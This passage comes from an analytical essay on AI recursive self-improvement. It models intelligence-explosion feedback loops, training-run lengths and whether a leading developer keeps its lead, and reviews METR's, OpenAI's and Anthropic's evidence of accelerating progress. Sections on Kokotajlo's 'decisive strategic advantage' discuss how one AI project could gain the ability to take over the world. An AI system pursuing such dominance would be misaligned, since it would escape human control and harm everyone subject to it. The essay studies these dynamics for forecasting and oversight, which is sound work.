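The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys, and Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so these figures aren't forecasts, but comparing the rows is still useful. Feedback far below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the case that peaks at 1.06, amplification ends well before AGI, yet the developer reaches superintelligence about 70 years earlier than without feedback. The gap is this large partly because progress without feedback would be so slow.

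### How developers could shorten training

Training time needn't stay at three months. Forethought points out that a longer run can produce a better model from the same chips, but the model arrives later. If progress became very fast, a model that took months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished, so developers would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

Developers could use better algorithms to shorten each training run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer can cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they fit into eight months.

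Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also make the model more capable, so acceleration slows. In its note on retraining, Forethought guesses that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the fastest explosions the most. In a more extreme case, where one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, developers need two.

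This estimate treats research and training as consecutive steps, although they can overlap. It also assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. If AI takes over the research suddenly, while training still takes months, the delay is much longer. Forethought built a simple spreadsheet model of this case. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity for different feedback strengths and lengths of the first training run.

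| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but every case still ends in a singularity. This is partly because the model adds training to the existing AI continuously and makes each improvement available immediately, so rounds have no minimum length. A version with complete training runs of fixed length could accelerate but, by Ord's argument, couldn't reach infinity. The table is better evidence that training time matters than of how long an explosion would take, and Forethought describes the note as rough.

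Halving the number of operations halves the training time only if the developer can still divide the work among as many chips as before. If some steps have to happen in sequence, they set a minimum training time, and Forethought accepts that retraining could then slow progress much more.

Developers can also improve AI systems without training a new model from scratch. They can write better instructions, fine-tune an existing model, make it cheaper to run, or improve its scaffolding (the software that gives it tools and organises its work). The retraining cases in the spreadsheet leave out these improvements, so progress could be faster than the table shows.

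Ord doubts that the quickest of these methods could sustain an explosion. An agent might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, the agent will probably soon run out of useful changes. Improvements to pretraining take months, and replacing the most advanced technology for making chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops considerably, but Ord expects each to have a minimum length.

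### The pace in a single year

A minimum time per round limits growth within a year only if the gain per round is also limited. If the gain keeps growing from round to round, as in the table for p = 1.2, progress accelerates even though the rounds stay the same length.

Ord finds it plausible that each round would instead multiply A by a roughly constant factor. The growth rate would rise as AI shortened the rounds, then level off once they reached their minimum length. A would keep growing at that high rate until it approached a ceiling. The acceleration would be temporary, but the faster growth would last much longer.

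The maximum for that pace depends on how long each round takes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. The table shows how much each round would have to improve efficiency to match that rate, and to make ten years of progress at that rate in one year.

| Time per round | To triple efficiency in a year | To fit ten such years into one |
|---|---|---|
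| 1 year | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| 3 months | 32% | 16 times |
| 1 month | 10% | 2.5 times |
| 1 week | 2% | 24% |

With three-month rounds, making a decade of progress in a year would require every new model to be 16 times as efficient to train as the one before, which would be extraordinary. With one-week rounds, a steady 24 per cent gain per round would be enough. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

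## Adding a competitor: whether a leader keeps its lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think that once AI systems do all AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, and at an accelerating pace. On this view, even a small initial lead becomes insurmountable. Ord makes the milder claim that RSI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

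Whether either claim is right depends on the feedback exponent, how much compute each developer has, how much the follower can copy, and whether the gap is measured in time or in efficiency. A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the leader's efficiency advantage shrinks or grows rapidly.

### Two developers a year apart

Suppose two developers follow the same equation, dA/dt = A^p, with the same fixed compute, and neither learns anything from the other. The leader starts at efficiency A = 1 in year 0, and the follower starts at the same level a year later. The follower repeats the leader's path one year late, so the time lead stays at one year whatever p is. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's and the absolute difference between them do depend on p, and the table gives both. These figures are worked examples based on the equation, not results from a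 published study.

| Year | Ratio if p = 0.5 | Difference | Ratio if p = 1 | Difference | Ratio if p = 1.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.72 | 4.67 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 2.75 | 2.72 | 34.5 | 32 | 3,027 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 5.75 | 2.72 | 13,923 | none | none |

The follower is where the leader was a year ago, so the ratio between them is the factor by which the leader grew over the past year. The ratio falls towards 1 if proportional growth slows and rises if it accelerates. The dominance doctrine is right about the ratio only when p is above 1, although the absolute difference grows in all three cases.

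On a scale like the ECI, which rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap in points between leader and follower depends on the ratio of their efficiencies. With p = 0.5, the follower would seem to be catching up on this scale even as the absolute difference in efficiency kept growing.

When p is above 1, a shorter lead eventually produces the same ratios, only later. With p = 1.2, the leader becomes a hundred times as efficient as its rival about eight months before the singularity if the rival is one year behind, and about 20 days before if the rival is one month behind. These figures ignore how long each round of improvement takes. If each round takes three months, a one-year lead gives a ratio of about 6 in year 4 instead of 32, and a rival one month behind would use the same generation of AI researchers as the leader for two months out of every three.

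### Giving the leader more compute

Now suppose the leader also has twice the compute. Compute enters the equation through k, which is proportional to C^λ, so with λ = 0.5 the leader's k is 1.41 times the follower's. When p is below 1, the starting levels matter less and less, and the ratio of their efficiencies approaches

(k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−p))

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the leader and the follower. The permanent ratio is 2 for p = 0.5 and 5.7 for p = 0.8. The leader also has twice as many chips, so its effective compute is 4 times the follower's for p = 0.5 and 11.3 times for p = 0.8.

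The effect of a head start fades over time. With p = 0.5, a leader that has twice the compute and a one-year head start is 2.15 times as efficient as the follower in year 10. If the two had started together, the leader would be 1.81 times as efficient. Both ratios approach 2 over time.

The time lead, by contrast, keeps growing, because a constant efficiency ratio takes longer to make up as growth slows. If both developers start together, the one with half the compute takes 1.41 times as long to reach any given level of efficiency. It needs more than 14 years to match the leader's year-10 efficiency, so the time lead at that point is over four years.

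A better-funded developer can overtake a rival even if it starts later. If it starts one year later with twice the compute, it takes the lead about 3.4 years after the rival began, for all three values of p in the table. With a two-year delay, this doubles to 6.8 years, and the developer still overtakes if p is 1 or less. With p = 1.2, however, the rival reaches its singularity in year 5, before the better-funded developer can catch up. In this model, a head start can permanently protect a developer from a rival with more compute only if p is above 1. Developers do lose their leads in practice, as OpenAI did when Anthropic overtook it on the ECI.

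Developers' compute is also growing. If it doubles every year for both leader and follower, a follower with half the leader's compute always has as much as the leader had a year earlier. With returns to research below 1, the time lead then settles at one year, however strong the feedback is. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the same twofold advantage gives a lead of only about seven months.

### The cost of starting late

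Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives a fixed delay for a developer that postpones its research. In this model, capability F runs from 0, where AI automates software engineering, to 1, where it beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Progress follows

dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share it spends on capability research. The function φ (phi) measures how productive research is with a model of capability F, so it represents the feedback loop. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of progress with respect to research compute.

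Compute doubles every six months in Gan's main scenario, whether or not the developer is doing research. A developer that waits a year to start research therefore begins with four times the compute. If it had planned to spend half its compute on research, it can now spend an eighth and use the same amount at each stage. It then reaches every milestone exactly twelve months late. Gan uses this result to show how a developer could study safety first, then follow its original plan with plenty of compute left for more safety work.

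The result assumes that the late developer has the same technology, uses its own best AI model for research and learns nothing from anyone else. Gan doesn't model the rival, so the fixed delay doesn't show who would be ahead.

The delay also stays fixed only because the developer chooses to use a smaller share of its compute. If it kept using half, Gan's equation implies that it would finish about 5.2 months late, given an original path of 18 months and an ε of 0.5. Gan does not publish this calculation, which gives the same answer for any φ. When compute is growing for everyone, a late starter can make up much of the lost time without copying anything.

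### Kokotajlo on decisive leads

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to take over the world, even in a "soft takeoff". By "soft takeoff" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He later found a mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

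The argument begins with the claim that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for world domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the lead needed should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. Kokotajlo thought a leading AI project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years, because a project with more private ideas would discover new ideas faster.

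His mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. (With steady acceleration, this is the case of p = 0.5. The distance between the cars grows while the ratio of the distances they have travelled falls towards 1.)

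The lead becomes even harder to keep if most ideas are public. If 90 per cent of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, the analogy gains a strong wind that pushes both cars and supplies 90 per cent of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks much more than it would without the wind. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

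He still thought the lead needed for a decisive advantage would shrink as progress sped up. He also thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have a large enough lead.

One commenter asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". In the two-developer model, if a takeover requires a large ratio lead, a constant one-year lead can become decisive when p is above 1 but becomes less and less useful when p is below 1. Kokotajlo's historical argument gives no way to tell which case applies to AI.

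### Copying, secrecy and revenue

Copying can be added to the two-developer model. Suppose that p is 1, that the follower starts one year behind, and that copying halves its shortfall every year, measured as a percentage of the leader's efficiency. The results, in another worked example, are:

| Years of copying | Time lead | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 2.72 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 months | 1.46 | 2.3 |
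| 2 | 2.1 months | 1.19 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 month | 1.09 | 4.3 |

These numbers illustrate Kokotajlo's wind analogy. The absolute difference between leader and follower more than doubles, but the follower ends up only a month behind. Once the lead is small, copying at this rate halves the lead time every year for any value of p. The ratio between leader and follower can still widen if growth accelerates enough. With p = 1.2, it starts to widen when growth passes about 350 per cent a year, roughly 17 months before the singularity. Faster research may not speed up leaks and imitation, so copying that is fast enough today might be too slow once growth accelerates.

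A follower that relies on copying also slows down if the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that progresses partly through its own research and partly by copying the leading country's discoveries, with copying closing about 11 per cent of the gap each month. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, twice its initial lag, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

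These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 81 per cent. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rate of copying to fit them. In the model, two followers with the same lag can need very different times to catch up, so the time lead is a poor guide to how long a leader could safely pause.

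*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case in which companies publish every capability finding immediately. They all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead or gain a commercial prize by rushing. In the main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they publish everything immediately, they slow to the pace they would choose together and take 69 months. In reality, companies publish late and keep some research private.

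Sharing could also strengthen the whole field's feedback loop. Burtsev extends the ratio of gain to hardening to several developers and finds that the field can be self-amplifying even if no developer is. For example, suppose each of two developers has a ratio of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains a further 0.5 from its rival's. Each developer's loop would fade in isolation, but an improvement that both have made has a combined ratio of 1.1, so it grows and RSI accelerates progress. The difference between the developers has a ratio of 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, so it shrinks faster than it would without sharing.

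A leader can try to prevent this by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo notes that secrecy may cost it money, because a company that doesn't sell its innovations can lose out to competitors that do. As a compromise, the leader can sell access to a model while keeping its training methods private, and it can use the revenue to buy more chips.

If the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's, the ratio of their efficiencies never settles. With returns to research of 0.5, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, but efficiency still eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If the leader's compute grew 3.3-fold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, the leader's advantage in effective compute would widen by about 74 per cent a year, or 16-fold in five years.

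Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. It treats the long-run competition between open and closed models as more about economics than ability.

### When cheap models catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually erode the benefit of even an exponentially growing advantage in spending. It compares a leading developer, whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one, whose budget stays at $1,000. For both, effective compute grows 1.4-fold a year from cheaper computing and 2.8-fold from better algorithms. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's about 14-fold.

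If both start with effective compute C₀ and reducible loss falls as compute to the power −α, the difference between their losses after t years is proportional to

(3.9^t C₀)^(−α) − (14^t C₀)^(−α)

The difference in loss starts at zero, grows as the leader pulls ahead, and then shrinks as both models approach the irreducible loss. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.155, the difference peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. With the exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the difference peaks after about ten years.

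The same curves also show the leader pulling away if the losses are compared as a ratio. The meek model's reducible loss is 1.9 times the leader's at the peak and about 7 times after ten years. Whether this matters depends on how people use the models.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, resolve this ambiguity with a general rule. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach that limit. A measure without an upper limit, given some mild conditions on its shape, is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute.

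If two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between their values of log C widens by the same amount every year. The gap in log log C stays constant, and the gap in any measure that grows more slowly shrinks, so log log C is the threshold between a widening gap and a shrinking one. The ECI rises roughly with log C, so a leader whose compute grows faster should keep extending its lead on the ECI.

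Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. This engineer eventually sees little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The other wants to give the AI the longest task it can complete with acceptable reliability, and so keeps gaining from the better model.

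Both effects appear in a simple model where a task consists of independent steps and fails if any step fails. The table compares a leader that gets 0.1 per cent of steps wrong with a follower that gets 1 per cent wrong.

| Steps in the task | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

If both developers cut their error rates tenfold, the gap between their success rates on ten-step tasks shrinks from about 9 percentage points to less than one. But the longest task that each completes half the time becomes ten times as long, going from 69 to 693 steps for the follower and from 693 to about 6,900 for the leader. The leader's longest task is still ten times as long as the follower's, and the difference in steps has grown tenfold.

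Chess has already gone through this change. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program no longer helps against humans, though it still helps against other programs. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that some rewards, such as a contract that several companies bid for, go only to the best competitor. A leader could keep winning those even if its advantage became tiny.

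Both papers assume that developers share progress in algorithms, but RSI could undermine that sharing. A company whose AI systems made most of the new discoveries could keep them secret, and the meek developer's effective compute would then grow more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the long-run result holds as long as some shared progress continues, though convergence could take much longer. On measures with a ceiling, the follower would then still approach the same ceiling as the leader, even if the leader's efficiency explodes, but possibly long after the leader has used its advantage.

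Evidence from past models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price had come very close to the best models on a difficult knowledge test. But when they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap with the best models seemed to stay constant or even grow. They considered the data inconclusive.

### Measured gaps between released models

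Most measurements of developers' leads compare closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

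The lag depends on when it is measured as well as on the models. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. For other major models, Raschka's figures for the lag at release range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo, with Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the ECI since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers may have trained on the public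 questions or tuned their models to them, which would make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

In the two-developer model, a steady time lead is compatible with any value of p, so these lags can't show whether the feedback loop is accelerating. A series of ratio leads would be more informative. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a ratio lead from METR's time horizons, on which open models lag by about 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also estimates that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

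On the ECI, however, the gap has grown slightly. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the average gap at three months, or about 7 points. Under the relation between compute and capability in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 7 points corresponds to about 2.9 times the effective compute, and the newer figure of 8 points to about 3.4 times. A single major release could shift either figure, so the increase is weak evidence that the leaders are pulling away.

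All of these figures describe released models, but the feedback loop depends on the models developers use internally. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a leader uses a new model in its own research for six months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models immediately. If the measured lag were three months, the true lag would be nine. If instead the follower held its models back, the true lag would be shorter than the measured one, and the follower might even be ahead.

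Release decisions affect how large a leader's lead appears. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had announced it about five months before they wrote, but gave access only to trusted defenders. They also found strong capabilities of this kind in GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. A comparison limited to publicly available models would leave out Mythos Preview and could make the follower look closer than it was. Even the announcement date is too late for measuring the feedback loop, because Anthropic's researchers could have used the model before then.

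Faster progress makes this problem worse. Holding back a model for six months hides a twofold advantage if efficiency doubles every six months, but a 64-fold advantage if it doubles every month. Rivals also have less to copy, since they can't study the answers of a model they can't use. To measure the lead that matters for RSI, an outside evaluator would need to know when each developer first used a model in its own research, how capable the model was and how much compute the developer gave it.

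## Checking the models against developers' measured progress

On a scale such as the ECI, which rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, the slope of the line over time reflects the growth rate of effective compute. Each candidate answer therefore predicts a different shape. If the speed-up fades, the slope rises when AI starts to help and later falls back towards its old value. If the gain is lasting but bounded, the slope rises to a higher level and stays there while compute keeps growing. Under self-sustaining acceleration, the slope would keep rising even if compute and staff stayed fixed.

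Telling these shapes apart takes a long time. Suppose a developer that used to gain 14 points a year gains 28 in the first year after AI begins to help. During that year, the slope could have fallen from 35 to 21 points a year, stayed at 28, or risen from 21 to 35. The table shows the total gain in each of these invented cases if the same trend continues into the second year.

| Months since AI began to help | Slope falling | Slope steady | Slope rising |
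|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 22.3 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 18 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 47.3 |

During the first year, the curved paths stay within 1.75 points of the straight one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong analysis of Anthropic's scores, found similar gaps, of 1.6 to 1.7 points, between models that seemed to be earlier and later versions of each other. A year of data can show that progress has sped up, but it provides very little evidence about whether the pace is still changing.

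An evaluator also has to subtract the effects of growing compute and staff. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. If the developer then starts increasing compute ninefold a year, its score rises 1.5 times as fast even though its algorithms improve no faster. Faster hiring is harder to spot because it raises efficiency through research, just as AI help does. Even if compute and staff keep growing at their usual rates, that growth may be what keeps a higher slope from falling back.

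### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best attempt so far at this kind of accounting is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team spent eleven weeks at the company and put in roughly the hours of two or three full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

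METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

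That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

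The result also depends on which AI models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. He argues that the newer internal models rule this out. dprkay tried fitting a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and found that it matched the data quite well with a slope 1.63 times the old one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the ratio to 1.69.

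The assessment is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much weaker evidence of how much. It measures what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, since its tasks have clear answers. It can't show whether the slope is still rising, for the reason given in the table.

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI help accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and says that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure matters most for RSI, but outsiders can't check it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

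dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a factor, and one of them calls it the largest. Another prefers an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except for the words "non-AI factor". None of this contradicts the 80 per cent figure, but it is a reason to treat that figure as an informed guess.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk, although Anthropic had judged otherwise. So even people with access to the internal data can disagree about when a speed-up has become large.

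### How much AI help a doubling requires

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

If only algorithms have sped up, they must have sped up by more than effective compute as a whole, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute has not sped up, labour must have risen by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

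The last step accounts for discoveries getting harder, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months this requires about a tenfold gain in labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, though the staff may overestimate their own gains and the calculation depends on a very simple model.

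A tenfold gain sounds like proof of a self-sustaining loop, but it isn't. At the new pace of about 29 AECI points a year, a tenfold gain in labour over one year comes to about 8 per cent per point. If labour accounts for half of research effort, effort rises by only 4 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. If the whole gain came in the last six months, the figure is 8 per cent. That is still too low for their main estimate, although it would be just enough if efficiency normally grows tenfold a year. (This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as a point on the ECI. None of these authors published the calculation.)

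The pace could double without a loop gain above 1 because more research effort raises the growth rate immediately, while the difficulty of further discoveries, β, slows progress only as discoveries accumulate. METR's data are therefore most useful for estimating the elasticity of research effort to capability, and provide very little evidence about β. A better test of β would be whether Anthropic could sustain the new pace if AI's contribution stopped growing.

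### Two laboratories, one step each

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the doubling. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. That change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data.

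In both cases, progress was roughly linear before and after the break. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up a year later may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. If each company doubled its pace once, the leading edge of the industry has not doubled its pace twice.

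This is a strong objection to reading the doubling as the start of an explosion. It also weakens the argument that only growing AI help could sustain a higher slope, since OpenAI's slope stayed high for a long time without much AI help. A developer that uses little compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount very quickly for a while, even if its total training compute grows at the usual rate. This extra growth ends once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total. dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again.

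METR's assessment is compatible with part of this explanation, because METR says that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure is about why progress is fast *now*. Both accounts could be right if reinforcement learning started the speed-up and AI research assistance then became its main cause. But the evidence for that change is in the redacted material, and readers can't tell from the public graph whether the cause changed or there was a single delayed step.

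Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing at the time a model answers. One of its four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted settings. A break in a benchmark index may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for, and a loop gain estimated from the index would have the same bias.

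### OpenAI's loss record

A model's loss measured before reinforcement learning avoids this particular problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that tracking this skill is the key to understanding progress. He published OpenAI's internal record so that developers could begin to agree on shared limits, even though publishing it lets competitors see where the company stands.

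The record uses log-perplexity, another name for the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. This corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which happens to fall within the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear.

Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of about 4 to 10.

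Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. If effective compute grows by a steady percentage each year, reducible loss falls by a steady percentage, so the absolute fall gets smaller each year. For the yearly fall to become seven times as large, effective compute would have to grow at least as much in one year as it previously did in seven. If it had been growing by 50 per cent a year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold a year.

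2022 to 2025 were probably not normal years for OpenAI's pretraining, so this is less surprising than it would otherwise be. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for further large training runs, which usually take three to four months each.

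gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the explanation to beat. A rough calculation suggests that the delay could account for much of the break. Nine months at the new rate lowers log-perplexity by about 0.12. Adding the 0.04 or so from the previous two years gives a fall of 0.16 over 33 months, or 0.06 a year. That is somewhat under three times the old slope, compared with seven times if all the recent progress was really made in 2026. The stored-up compute might explain the rest, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check.

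The choice of test could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more or better code would lower this loss more than loss on ordinary prose.

OpenAI's record is good evidence that the growth of effective compute in pretraining has sped up recently. But it does not separate compute from algorithms, or AI's discoveries from delayed human ones, so it does little to narrow the range for the feedback model's loop gain.

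### Why benchmarks show no matching break

If OpenAI's base models suddenly began to improve several times as fast, we would expect their benchmark scores to start rising faster too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, addressed this discrepancy in a research note on 5 December 2026.

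The note's proposed explanation is that models differ in a second skill, how well they turn a longer answer into a better one. Both indices let models set the length of their own answers, so progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. The note also suggests that the balance between the two skills has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

This would fit OpenAI's history well. From late 2024 the company made rapid progress with reasoning while its loss was nearly flat, and in 2026 its loss fell quickly. If gains from reasoning slowed around then, the benchmark line could stay straight throughout. But the researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

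Alternatively, capability may respond only weakly to a lower loss. That would reduce the loop gain, because the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is one of its three factors. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by testing old and new models with the same limit on answer length. If the gains from lower loss are real, the break should then appear in the benchmark scores too.

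### Anthropic's loss curve and the role of algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved results on measures such as the ECI but barely changed loss. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

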